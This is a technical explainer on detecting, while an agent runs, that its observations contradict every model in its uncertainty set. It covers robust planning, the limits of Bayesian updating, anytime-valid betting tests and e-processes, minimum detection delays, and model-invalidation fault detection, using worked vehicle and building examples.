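# Detecting at runtime that observations contradict every model in an agent's uncertainty set

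## What does it mean for observations to contradict every model an agent has?

A software agent that plans ahead needs a model of what is likely to follow each action it could take. Any such model is an estimate, and an agent that relies on a single estimate can do badly when it is wrong. A common remedy is to give the agent a set of candidate models and have it choose the behaviour whose worst result across those models is best. This protects the agent in every environment the set covers, but elsewhere it may keep planning for environments it is not in. Runtime detection of misspecification means trying to recognise, while the agent is operating and from its observations alone, that its environment is outside the set.

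Suppose a vehicle's wheels sometimes slip, and every model in its uncertainty set gives a slip probability between 0.05 and 0.20 per step. On its current road, the actual probability is 0.40, and slips are independent from one step to the next.

### Planning against the worst model

Researchers usually set the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees the current state, takes an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. For the vehicle, the only uncertain part of the MDP is the probability of a slip.

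The uncertainty set is the collection of environment models that an agent treats as possible and plans against. It can be a finite list, such as four models with slip chances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. A Bayesian agent gives each model a weight, updates the weights as data arrive to form its posterior, and can plan against the models that hold most of the weight. Other agents use an ensemble of separately trained models and often treat the spread of the models' predictions as a measure of doubt. The set can also be a ball, which contains a central estimate and everything within some distance of it. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, put balls and ellipsoids around a simulator's transition probabilities. The vehicle's interval is also a ball, with a radius of 0.075 around an estimate of 0.125.

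A pessimistic policy does best under the worst model in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as maximising over policies π the minimum, over models P in the set, of the return R(π, P). Call the resulting value z*. If the true environment is in the set, the policy's true return cannot fall below z*, because z* is already the minimum over a collection that includes the truth. So when designers build the set from random data,

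P(true return ≥ z*) ≥ P(truth is in the set).

Designers typically size a ball to contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, as *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) describes, and the return guarantee then holds with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the data. If the vehicle's designers collected their data in summer, a 95 per cent guarantee does not cover a road that has since iced over.

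Newer planners still assume that the uncertainty set contains the true model. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derive bounds for a tree-search planner that hold with certainty, but only for the worst-case value over a given set. In their experiments with slip probabilities, they chose the set's radius so that it contained the true model. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same gap in learning from fixed datasets, where existing guarantees assume that the learner's class of functions contains the right one exactly.

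Misspecification means that the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the truth to lie outside the closure of the set, so a truth that the models can approximate arbitrarily closely does not count. Misspecification need not be dangerous. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent stays safe even when the truth is outside its set, as long as its worst-case prediction is at least as bad as reality. A true slip chance of 0.01 would also contradict the vehicle's models, but would only make it drive more slowly than necessary. A slip chance of 0.40 is a problem because it is higher than any of the models allow.

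### A pessimist that can hold any model

An agent might avoid this problem if its set of models were enormous. Cohen and Hutter (2020) come about as close to this as anyone in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a positive prior weight. At every step, it takes models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy.

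Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, possibly a catastrophe that the designers could not describe in advance. The probability that the agent never brings E about for the first time on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where μ is the true environment, w(μ) its prior weight, and c_E a positive constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a doctored copy of the truth, identical to μ until E happens and paying zero reward for ever afterwards. While E has not happened, both models predict the same things, so their weights stay in the fixed ratio c_E. If μ keeps a reasonable weight, the doctored copy does too, and with β close enough to 1 it is always among the models the agent plans against. Causing E is worthless under that model, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor. What remains is to show that the weight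 of μ seldom collapses, and Cohen and Hutter prove this from the fact that μ generates the data.

The bound depends heavily on w(μ). With β = 0.9999 and c_E = 0.1, it is 0.90 when w(μ) = 0.01 and zero when w(μ) = 0.001. If μ is missing from the list, there is no bound. The harm bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) have the same form, with the prior weight of the true theory in the denominator.

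Cohen and Hutter note that a list of all semicomputable environments (roughly, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below) would make it innocuous to assume that the agent's models include the true environment. Nobody can run an agent with that list, though, and they accept that theirs is tractable only when the model class is very simple. Any agent one could deploy therefore has a set that may leave out the true environment. The option of asking the mentor doesn't solve this, because the agent defers when values computed from its own models suggest that the mentor could do better, and that does not test whether those models fit.

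### Impossible observations and improbable ones

Data contradict a set of models most clearly when every model in the set gives probability zero to something that happened. In a small example of Grand-Clément's, an action leads from a start state to a good state or a bad one, after which the agent returns to the start. The set has two models, one in which the action always leads to the good state and one in which it always leads to the bad state. If the agent takes the action twice and lands in the good state and then the bad one, each model is contradicted by one of the outcomes. This contradiction is logical, so it can't be a false alarm if the sensors are right. It can also arise when the set is a ball around an estimate. In the sets that Massas and Indelman use, a state with probability zero under the central estimate has probability zero under every model in the ball, so a single visit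 to that state would refute them all.

Every model the vehicle has allows a slip or no slip at each step, so no record of slips is impossible under any of them. Observations can therefore contradict the models only statistically, by being very improbable under all of them. Forty or more slips in 100 steps is such an event. The model with a slip probability of 0.20 gives it the highest probability, about 4 in a million. Rejecting the set means concluding from data like these that no model in it fits, with a stated probability of being wrong.

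Low probability alone is not enough to contradict the set. If the slip chance really were 0.20, a typical record of 100 steps would have 20 slips, and the probability of that exact sequence would be about 2 in 10²². Long records are improbable under every model, including the true one. An improbable event counts against the set if somebody singled it out beforehand, and a record counts against the set if it is much more probable under some rival explanation.

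It also matters whether the agent's models describe an environment that stays the same over time. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes the distinction from Garud Iyengar's 2005 paper on robust planning. In the static version, the same unknown probabilities apply whenever the agent meets a given state and action, while in the dynamic version they may differ at each encounter, so long as they stay in the set. Planners can often ignore this distinction, because a changing environment is no worse for the agent than the worst constant one when the set lets the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the rest and the agent follows one fixed rule.

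A monitor must account for whether the model can change over time. Suppose the vehicle records 25 slips in 500 steps and then 100 slips in the next 500. The best-fitting constant slip chance is 0.125, but a model that switches from 0.05 to 0.20 halfway gives the record a probability more than 10¹¹ times higher. The data therefore contradict every fixed model in the set but are consistent with a varying one. Similarly, the two conflicting outcomes in Grand-Clément's example do not contradict the set if the environment may switch between visits. A true slip chance of 0.40 lies outside the vehicle's set whether or not the model can vary, because no step may have a slip chance above 0.20.

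### How fast the evidence builds up

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence, in nats per observation, that data from one distribution provide against another. A nat is a natural-logarithm unit, so one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

For the vehicle, compare the truth, 0.40, with the nearest model in the set, 0.20. When a wheel slips, the truth had given that outcome twice the probability, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, against the model. When it does not slip, the model had the better prediction (0.80 against 0.60) and wins back 0.288 nats. Slips make up 40 per cent of steps, so the average is

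0.40 × 0.693 − 0.60 × 0.288 ≈ 0.105 nats per step.

The other models have larger divergences of 0.183 nats for 0.15, 0.311 for 0.10 and 0.556 for 0.05. Evidence against the whole set can build up no faster than evidence against its best member, so the smallest divergence, 0.105 nats, sets the limit. A model that gives probability zero to something that can happen has infinite divergence, and observing that event logically contradicts the model.

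Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extends the measure to data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones, as an agent's observations usually do. The divergence becomes the long-run rate at which the probability of the whole record under a model shrinks relative to its probability under the true process.

### Why Bayesian updating cannot raise the alarm

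An agent that updates its beliefs on every observation still needs a separate check for observations that contradict every model, because updating changes the models' weights only when the models gave the observation different probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the observation, then divides by the total over the set so that the weights sum to one. If every model gave the observation a tenth of the probability it should have, that factor of a tenth cancels in the division, and the weights come out the same as if the probabilities had been right.

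Give the vehicle the four-model list with equal prior weights, and let slips arrive at exactly their average rate:

| Steps | Slips | Posterior weight on 0.20 | How many times better 0.40 predicts the record than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 82% | 8 |
| 50 | 20 | 98% | 187 |
| 100 | 40 | 99.96% | 35,000 |

The two right-hand columns rise together, so the agent becomes more confident in 0.20 as the evidence against all four models grows. Shalizi proves, under certain conditions on the prior and the data, that a model's posterior density changes at a long-run exponential rate equal to the smallest divergence in the set minus the model's own. This rate is 0.105 − 0.183 for 0.15, a loss of about 0.079 nats per step, and zero for 0.20. The subtraction cancels the 0.105 that measures the failure of the whole set. By step 50, an agent built like Cohen and Hutter's, with β at 0.95, would be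 planning against 0.20 alone, so it would have no other models to consider when looking for the worst case.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, trace the difficulty to the prior: a Bayesian agent's beliefs never leave the range of models it started with. The agent also assigns probability zero, in advance, to the data on which it would fail to converge to the truth. It can also become confident in a model that is no better than the alternatives. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a Bayesian with two models that are equally far from the truth. For example, if a fair coin is tossed 100 times and the two models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, one of them ends up with more than 99 per cent of the weight in about three runs out of four.

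Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis requires someone to supply a new model, because updating on it requires the probability of the data given that none of the listed models is true. Gelman and Shalizi add that even with that probability, the catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially. They instead propose checking the model outside the updating process, by asking whether the data look like data the model would produce.

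### What a monitor has to trade

A monitor is a procedure that does this checking during deployment. It reads the observations and may raise an alarm. Its false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that it ever raises one even though some model in the set is true. A low α is hard to guarantee for a vehicle that checks at every step, and e-processes, which are running measures of evidence against a whole set of models, are designed to provide that guarantee. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of misspecification and the alarm. After the alarm, the agent switches to a fallback policy, such as stopping or asking for help.

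A smaller α requires more evidence, which takes more steps on the ice to collect at 0.105 nats per step. This delay has to be compared with the time to harm, which is the number of steps from the start of misspecification to the first serious or irreversible damage. An alarm is useful only if it leaves the fallback enough of that time to work.

The models can still be wrong when a monitor raises no alarm. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that tests can show that a model is misspecified but never that it is well specified. A true slip chance of 0.21 would lie outside the vehicle's set, just as 0.40 does, but would yield only about 0.0003 nats of evidence per step, less than 1/300 of the amount at 0.40.

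## How can one test reject a whole set of models while checking at every step?

The road may ice over at any time, so the vehicle's monitor has to check after every step. An ordinary significance test rejects a model when the p-value is below a chosen level. The p-value is the probability, if the model were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the result is the number of slips, and the model to test is 0.20, because it makes a high count more probable than any other model in the set does. A single test at the 5 per cent level, at a step chosen in advance, wrongly rejects the set at most 5 per cent of the time, but if the test is repeated after every step, the chance of at least one wrong rejection can exceed 5 per cent.

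### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

Suppose the slip chance really is 0.20. Two slips in the first two steps have probability 0.04, so the test raises a false alarm at step 2 in 4 per cent of runs. Three slips in the first four steps also trigger it, which adds another 1.3 per cent. The false-alarm probability has passed 5 per cent by step 4, and it keeps rising towards 1 because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the excess of slips over their expected number, measured in standard deviations, eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

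Hao and Chan (2026) measured the effect in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample's distribution with the one a model predicts. When they repeated the test after every observation at a nominal 5 per cent significance level, it rejected a true model in 60 to 63 per cent of runs within 2,500 observations, and in 64 to 66 per cent within 5,000. Statisticians have known of the problem since at least the 1940s and call it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

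One remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm probability, α, among the checks. If the test at step t uses the level 6α/(π²t²), the levels add up to α over an unlimited number of steps. But with α = 0.01, this monitor needs at least 25 slips to raise an alarm at step 50, and a road with a slip chance of 0.40 produces 20 on average. In Hao and Chan's simulations, the same scheme kept false alarms to about 1.5 per cent but had little power to detect wrong models. The scheme is stricter than necessary because it treats each check as a new chance for error, although the record at step 50 is almost the same as the record at step 49.

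### Testing by betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a different approach, in which a gambler bets against the model. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each observation, stakes all the money they have on its outcome. They may choose any bet whose expected payoff under the model is no more than the stake. If the model is true, no strategy makes money reliably, so a large fortune is evidence against the model. The gambler's wealth is a test martingale if every bet is exactly fair under the model, and a test supermartingale if some are unfavourable.

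By Ville's inequality, if the model is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. No bet was favourable, so the expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. That expectation is at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so the probability cannot exceed α. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) recounts that Jean Ville's original result concerned binary sequences. A record of slips is one such sequence. A monitor that raises its alarm at wealth 1/α is anytime-valid, meaning that its false-alarm probability is at most α however often and however long it checks.

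For the vehicle, let the gambler bet on 0.40 against 0.20. The payoff per unit staked is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under 0.40 divided by its probability under 0.20. A slip multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.20 = 2, and a step without a slip multiplies it by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the slip chance is p, the expected multiplier is

2p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 + 1.25p.

This equals 1 at p = 0.20 and is less than 1 for every smaller p, so one bet tests the whole interval. The same bet works if the slip chance varies from step to step, even if it depends on everything that has happened so far, as long as it never exceeds 0.20. Ville's inequality only requires each bet to be fair or unfavourable when the gambler makes it.

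On ice, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.105 nats per step, which equals the KL divergence between 0.40 and 0.20. With α = 0.01, the alarm comes at a wealth of 100, or 4.6 nats, which takes about 4.6/0.105 = 44 steps on average. The final slip usually takes the wealth somewhat past 100, which adds two or three steps. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 30 steps. Each tenfold reduction in α adds another 22 steps, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million needs about 132.

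These figures assume that the gambler has 1 unit when the ice begins. On a good road the bets lose money. After 100 steps with a slip chance of 0.05, the gambler would typically have about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ units left, and recovering the loss would take about 228 steps on ice. The gambler can limit this delay by holding money in reserve and starting a new bet at every step t with a share 6/(π²t²) of the original unit. The total is still a test supermartingale, and if the ice begins at step 101, the extra delay is at most about 93 steps.

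### When no single bet will do

The slip example is easy because every model in the set lies on the same side of the true slip chance. Suppose instead that the set contained two models, 0.05 and 0.20, and the true slip chance were 0.10. The expected payoff of a bet on the next step is a linear function of the slip chance. A permitted bet has an expected payoff of at most 1 at both 0.05 and 0.20, so its expected payoff is also at most 1 at 0.10, and it cannot gain on average.

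The solution is to play two games in parallel, one against each model, and to count only the smaller wealth. Betting on 0.10 gains 0.021 nats per step against 0.05 and 0.037 against 0.20, so the smaller wealth reaches 100 after about 223 steps. Whichever model is true, the smaller wealth can't exceed the wealth in the game against that model, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the latter ever becomes large. A running measure of evidence that never exceeds such a gambler's wealth for every model in the set is called an e-process. It supports the same alarm rule as a single test martingale, with the same false-alarm guarantee.

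These parallel games test the claim that one of the two models holds throughout, which is narrower than the claim the single bet tested. If the environment may switch between the models, a constant slip chance of 0.10 doesn't contradict them, because a road with a slip chance of 0.20 on a random third of the steps and 0.05 on the rest gives the same distribution of records.

For some sets, no single bet can make money. Gangrade, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2023) prove in *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* that every test supermartingale for the set of all Gaussian distributions is constant or falling. A sufficiently narrow Gaussian can be centred on almost any outcome, so a bet that paid more than its stake there would make money on average under that Gaussian. An e-process can still gain against this set, because each of its games has to be fair under only one model.

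### Betting without knowing what has gone wrong

The bet on 0.40 is ideal when the true slip chance is 0.40, but that chance is rarely known in advance. If it were 0.28, which is still well outside the set, the bet would lose 0.013 nats per step and the alarm might never come. The bet breaks even at a slip chance of about 0.29.

The gambler could divide the initial money equally among four bets, for example on 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, all against 0.20. The total is at least a quarter of what the best of the four would have earned with all the money, so dividing it lowers the logarithm of the total by at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Making up that difference takes about 13 extra steps if the true probability is 0.40. All four bets lose money on average if the true probability is below 0.20, so this monitor also does not detect roads that are safer than the models predict.

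A more general method is universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) introduced in *Universal Inference*. In its sequential form, it needs a predictor that assigns probabilities to each observation before seeing it. The evidence after n observations is

E_n = (probability the predictor gave the record) / (highest probability any model in the set gives the record).

If some model in the set is true, the denominator of E_n is at least as large as that model's probability for the record. E_n is then no larger than the wealth of a gambler who uses the predictor to bet against the true model, so E_n is an e-process. If the gambler plays a separate game against each model, using the same predictor in every game, E_n equals the smallest wealth across the games.

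Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, analyses a version with a very simple predictor. It predicts each outcome in proportion to how often that outcome has occurred so far, after adding half a count to each. For the vehicle, the predicted slip chance is

(slips so far + ½) / (steps so far + 1),

which starts at one half and moves towards the true rate. The denominator is easy to compute, since the best model in the interval is the observed slip frequency, or the nearest endpoint if the frequency is outside the interval.

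Learning the slip rate takes time. After 50 steps with 20 slips, the gambler who bet on 0.40 from the start has 187, while Shekhar's e-process is at 21. If slips arrive at exactly their average rate, the e-process reaches 100 after about 66 steps, compared with 44 for the gambler. But it can detect any fixed slip chance outside the interval, although at 0.28 it would take about 430 steps. It would also eventually raise an alarm on a road with a slip chance of 0.01, where the models are wrong but harmless.

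In general, the loss is about (m − 1)/2 × ln n nats after n observations, where m is the number of possible outcomes. The vehicle has m = 2, and ten possible outcomes would make this term nine times as large. A designer who can guess the likely kinds of failure therefore has good reason to bet on them directly.

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, illustrate the loss of power in a standard problem, detecting within 100 observations that a normal distribution has mean 0.3 rather than 0. An ordinary test applied once at the end succeeds 91 per cent of the time. The likelihood-ratio bet succeeds 79 per cent of the time if the gambler knows the value 0.3, but only 47 per cent if the gambler has to estimate it along the way.

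Their main result is that this loss of power is avoidable when the number of observations is fixed in advance. At each step, the monitor computes the probability, under the model, that the final test will reject given the data so far. This running value is anytime-valid and ends with the same verdict as the ordinary test, but it can reject outright before the end only once the final test is certain to reject. For a 100-step drive with α = 0.01, the final test rejects at 31 slips, which take about 78 steps to accumulate on a road with a slip chance of 0.40. The method therefore preserves power at the end of the drive but raises the alarm too late for a vehicle on ice.

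### The shortest possible delay

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test can avoid a certain minimum delay. Let Q be the true distribution of each observation, and let D be the smallest KL divergence from Q to any model in the set. If a monitor has false-alarm probability at most α and is certain to raise an alarm eventually under Q, then

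expected delay ≥ log(1/α) / D.

For any model P in the set, the average evidence against P by the time of the alarm is the expected delay times KL(Q, P). This is at least the divergence between Q and P when we record only whether an alarm ever came, because discarding information cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. An alarm has probability 1 under Q and at most α under P, so this divergence is at least log(1/α). The expected delay times KL(Q, P) is therefore also at least log(1/α). This holds for every P in the set, and the model with the smallest KL(Q, P) gives the strongest bound on the delay.

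For the vehicle with α = 0.01, the minimum is 44 steps. The bet on 0.40 against 0.20 comes within about three steps of it, so a better statistical test could save only about three steps at most. A much earlier alarm requires accepting more false alarms, using a smaller set, or observing something more informative than slips. The theorem assumes independent observations, though an analogous bound exists for finite Markov chains.

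Shekhar proves that when each observation has finitely many possible values and the set is closed and convex, as the vehicle's interval is, the ratio of the universal test's expected delay to the minimum tends to 1 as α shrinks. This happens because the evidence lost while learning the true distribution grows more slowly than the evidence required. But with slips at their average rate, the test still takes about 50 per cent longer than the minimum at α = 0.01, and about 20 per cent longer at α = 0.000001.

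Truths close to the set take longer to detect. At a slip chance of 0.21, the minimum delay is about 15,000 steps. Agrawal and colleagues also consider a monitor that must eventually detect every truth outside the set, however close. For a fixed α, as truths approach a single model in the set, nearly all of them require an expected delay of at least the order of (1/D) log log(1/D). The log log factor comes from the same endless fluctuations that make repeated significance tests fail.

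### Testing without naming an alternative

A slip either happens or doesn't, but many sensors give continuous readings, and a model could be wrong about the shape of their distribution in many ways. Hao and Chan's e-spacings test, from November 2026, lets us bet against such a model without first specifying how it might be wrong.

The test converts each reading into the model's probability of a reading no larger than that one. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor sorts the values seen so far and finds the widest gap between neighbours. Under the model, the chance that the next value lands in that gap equals the gap's width. If the gap exists because the model assigns too much probability to readings that seldom occur, the true chance is lower, and the gambler can profit by betting that the next value will land elsewhere. After t − 1 values, Hao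 and Chan bet as though the chance of landing in the gap were (log t)/t. A second version bets on many wide gaps together and is better at finding broad errors. A third switches between the first two according to which has earned more.

In their simulations the false-alarm rate was between 2 and 5 per cent at a nominal 5 per cent. They also tried the switching version on readings from ageing gas sensors, comparing later readings with a reference sample. Over 1,000 repetitions of up to 120 comparisons each, it took an average of 69 comparisons to detect the change, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a divided budget took 98, counting failures as 120. The switching version detected the change in 91 per cent of repetitions and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 76 per cent. In one run the gap was much larger than average, with 17 comparisons against 88.

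The main limitation for an agent with an uncertainty set is that the test handles only one fully specified distribution at a time. Hao and Chan suggest running it against every model and taking the minimum, but they leave this to future work and warn that it may lose power. With several sensors, the test may also never detect the error if each converted value is evenly spread on its own but the values depend on one another in a way the model rules out.

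### What large sets cost

Adding models to a set can only reduce the smallest divergence to the truth. If the vehicle's interval ran up to 0.30 instead of 0.20, the minimum delay at α = 0.01 would rise from 44 steps to 204. If it ran up to 0.40, there would be nothing to detect. Enlarging the set to make the agent more cautious therefore makes the remaining errors slower to find, whichever test is used.

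The choice of test can slow detection further. Suppose the slip chance may take any value between 0.05 and 0.20 at every step. Universal inference divides by the likelihood under the best sequence of models in hindsight, which gives every slip a probability of 0.20 and every step without a slip 0.95. Even if the predictor uses the true slip chance of 0.40 from the start, the evidence grows by only 0.0015 nats per step, and an alarm takes about 3,000 steps. The direct bet against 0.20 is valid for the same set and still takes 44 steps. This bet is an example of reverse information projection, which bets against the member or mixture of the set nearest to the expected alternative. Ramdas and colleagues note that where this method yields an e-process directly, it always does at least as well as universal inference.

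The loss is not always severe. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports a comparison in which universal inference gave confidence sets less than twice as wide as the standard ones. Shi and Drton prove in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) that, in their setting, universal inference detects departures at the same rate as the classical likelihood-ratio test. Both results concern a single analysis of a fixed sample, so they are weak evidence about delay in a monitor that runs continuously.

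Computation is often the harder problem. For a finite list of models, such as an ensemble of trained networks with fixed weights, the monitor can keep a running log-probability for each and take the largest. For a continuous set, it generally has to search for the best-fitting model again after every observation. If the search misses that model, the denominator is too small and the evidence too large, so the false alarm rate can exceed α. Wasserman and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the highest probability is enough to keep the guarantee, though a loose bound delays the alarm.

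Shekhar also describes a method that avoids this search. At each step, the monitor chooses a function that separates past observations from the models' predictions, and bets that the next observation will score highly on it. To keep the bet fair, the monitor needs an upper limit on the expected payoff under every model in the set. Standard optimisation methods can find this limit when the set is convex and has few parameters. A small correction to the wealth can allow for an occasional wrong limit. For high-dimensional data such as images, Shekhar suggests training one neural network to imitate the models and another to distinguish its output from real observations. This training does not ensure that the bets are fair, so the monitor would lose the false-alarm guarantee.

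## When can a contradiction be proved outright?

Evidence can only make the vehicle's slip models improbable, but if models put hard limits on physical quantities, some records are impossible under them. Suppose the vehicle's models also describe its brakes. Under all of them, each step of braking reduces the speed by 2 to 3 m/s, and the speed sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 m/s. The models assign no probabilities within those limits. On ice, a step of braking reduces the speed by only 1 m/s.

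Suppose every model predicts that braking cuts speed by at least 2 m/s per step, and the designers assume the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 m/s. The sensor then reads 20, 19 and 18 m/s over two steps of braking. The first two readings fit the models only if the true speed fell from 20.5 to 18.5 m/s, which makes the middle reading 0.5 m/s too high. The last two fit only if it fell from 19.5 to 17.5 m/s, which makes the middle reading 0.5 m/s too low. No sequence of true speeds fits all three readings, so either every model is false or the sensor is less accurate than the designers assumed.

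### Searching for a history that fits

Harirchi and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this reasoning into a general procedure, model invalidation, for machines in which software controls a physical process. At each step k, the machine has a hidden state x_k, a known input u_k and a measured output y_k, with

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + f,

y_k = C x_k + η_k.

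The measurement noise η_k and the entries of A, B, C and f stay within fixed limits, though those entries may change at every step. A model can also have several modes, each with its own matrices, and switch between them unobserved.

The consistency set contains every sequence of states, noise values, parameter values and modes that obeys these equations and limits and matches the recorded inputs and outputs. Each member is one possible history of the machine. If the set is empty, the model could not have produced the data.

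An empty set cannot be a false alarm if the limits are right. When the machine follows the model, its actual history is in the set, however long the record is. This holds even if the noise is not random or not independent from one step to the next. Because the parameters may change at every step, an empty set also rules out environments that vary within the limits.

The monitor only has to check whether the set is empty. Harirchi and Ozay express this check as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each mode and time step, an unknown a is 1 if the mode is active and 0 otherwise, and exactly one mode is active at each step. A mode's equations may be violated by up to M(1 − a), where M is large enough that they impose no constraint when a = 0. The product of an unknown parameter and an unknown state is not linear, so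 a new unknown replaces each such product, with limits that follow from the parameter's range.

If M is large enough, the program has no solution exactly when the model is invalid. Such an M exists whenever the states are bounded. Some earlier methods compared the data with an enlarged approximation of what the model could produce, so they also avoided false alarms but could miss real contradictions.

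### A limit on the delay

Every new observation makes the program larger. With four modes, there are about 65,000 mode sequences over 8 steps and about 10⁶⁰ over 100. Solvers don't try them all, but in Harirchi and Ozay's experiments the running time still grew with the length of the record and the number of modes. Discarding old observations would keep the program small, but it could remove the ones that contradict the model.

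It is safe to discard them if the designers have a fault model, a second model of how the machine behaves after a particular failure. The fault is T-detectable if no record of T inputs and outputs fits both the normal model and the fault model. Suppose the vehicle's fault is ice. Over k steps of braking, the reading falls by at most k + 1 on ice and by at least 2k − 1 under the normal models. Over two steps, both allow a fall of exactly 3. Over three steps, ice allows at most 4 and the normal models require at least 5. Three steps give four readings, so T = 4.

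Suppose a T-detectable fault begins and persists. After T observations, the most recent T all come from the faulty machine, and that sequence could not have occurred under the normal model. A monitor that checks only the last T observations at each step will therefore raise an alarm within T observations of the fault's start. This limit holds in every run, whereas the delays for betting monitors were averages that individual runs could greatly exceed.

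Designers can find T before deployment by searching for a record that fits both models, increasing the length from 1 until no such record exists. The search covers all permitted inputs, so T does not depend on what the agent does. But a finite T may not exist, and proving that it doesn't can be very hard for models that switch between modes. For the simplest models, with one mode, n state variables and no noise, inputs or parameter uncertainty, the search can stop at length 2n + 1, because two models that share a record of that length share one of every length.

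### A stuck valve in a heated building

Harirchi and Ozay tested the method on a simulated building with four rooms and two concrete slabs, heated by warm water from two pumps. The six state variables are the temperatures of the rooms and slabs. The monitor measures them every five minutes, with an error of at most 0.05 degrees, but does not observe which pumps are on. In the simulated fault, the second pump's valve sticks halfway, which halves the heat transfer. This is hard to notice because the temperatures can stay within their usual range.

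The search took 37 seconds to find T = 8, or 40 minutes of readings, whereas an earlier method of theirs took 10,008 seconds. In a simulated run, the valve stuck at reading 51 and the monitor raised the alarm at reading 53. T is the worst case, and most faulty records become impossible sooner.

They also calculated T for different choices of sensors:

| Temperatures measured | T with no noise or uncertainty | T with noise and uncertainty |
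|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 | 6 |
| Both slabs, two rooms | 2 | 6 |
| Second slab, two rooms | 2 | 7 |
| Four rooms, neither slab | 2 | more than 100 |

The paper does not explain why T is 6 here for the fully measured building and 8 in the main analysis. Either way, the sensor on the second slab matters most. Without it or the other slab's sensor, an error of 0.05 degrees and a small uncertainty about the outdoor temperature can hide the fault for over eight hours in the worst case.

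A valve that closes properly but opens only halfway has no finite T, because the building behaves normally as long as the second pump is off. Harirchi and Ozay therefore define a weaker property that counts from a moment when the pump is on, which gives a T of 8. In their simulation, the fault had no visible effect for 30 readings, and the monitor detected it as soon as the pump came on. They suggest that a fault with no visible effect may not matter much in operation. That is reasonable for a heating valve, but weak brakes also have no visible effect until the vehicle brakes, and detecting them then may be too late. An agent could choose inputs that expose such a fault early, if it can do so safely.

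*Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (Harirchi, Yong and Ozay, 2017) reports similar figures for a simulated air-conditioning system with a reading every ten minutes. T was 4 for a fan at half speed, 8 for a chiller pump at half speed and 16 for a biased humidity sensor, so the longest guaranteed delay was 2 hours 40 minutes.

### What the limits hide

The guarantee against false alarms depends entirely on the limits. Suppose the noise in the heated building were Gaussian, and the designers had set the limit of 0.05 degrees at three standard deviations. The noise in at least one of the six sensors would then exceed the limit about once every five hours. A small excess would not always empty the consistency set, because the other limits often leave room for it, but false alarms would be possible. With the limit at five standard deviations, an excess would occur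 about once in three years, but the limit would be two-thirds wider and would hide more faults. The designers still have to trade false alarms against delay, but they do so when they choose the limits, without stating an α.

In the vehicle example, wider limits quickly add to the delay. If the sensor's error could reach 1 m/s, T would rise from 4 readings to 6. If instead the models allowed a step of braking to slow the vehicle by as little as 1.2 m/s, T would be 12. If they allowed it to slow the vehicle by as little as 1 m/s, the uncertainty set would include the icy road, and the pessimistic policy would plan for ice on every road.

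Harirchi and colleagues propose a distinguishability index that can show when waiting longer will not help. It measures how much noise it would take to make the normal and faulty machines produce the same record, as a fraction of the most that the limits permit. The index usually rises with the length of the record. In one of their examples, it levelled off below 1 after about five observations, which suggests that noise within the limits could hide the fault indefinitely. Better sensors could still make the fault detectable by lowering the noise limits below the level where the index settled.

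The limit on the delay also applies only to modelled faults. Harirchi and colleagues run one monitor for the normal model and, once it raises an alarm, another for each fault model. The observations may contradict every fault model too. An alarm of that kind is as well founded as any other, but nothing limits how long it takes to arrive. A moving window may never catch an unmodelled fault whose contradictions appear only over a record longer than the window.

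### Monitors derived from safety proofs

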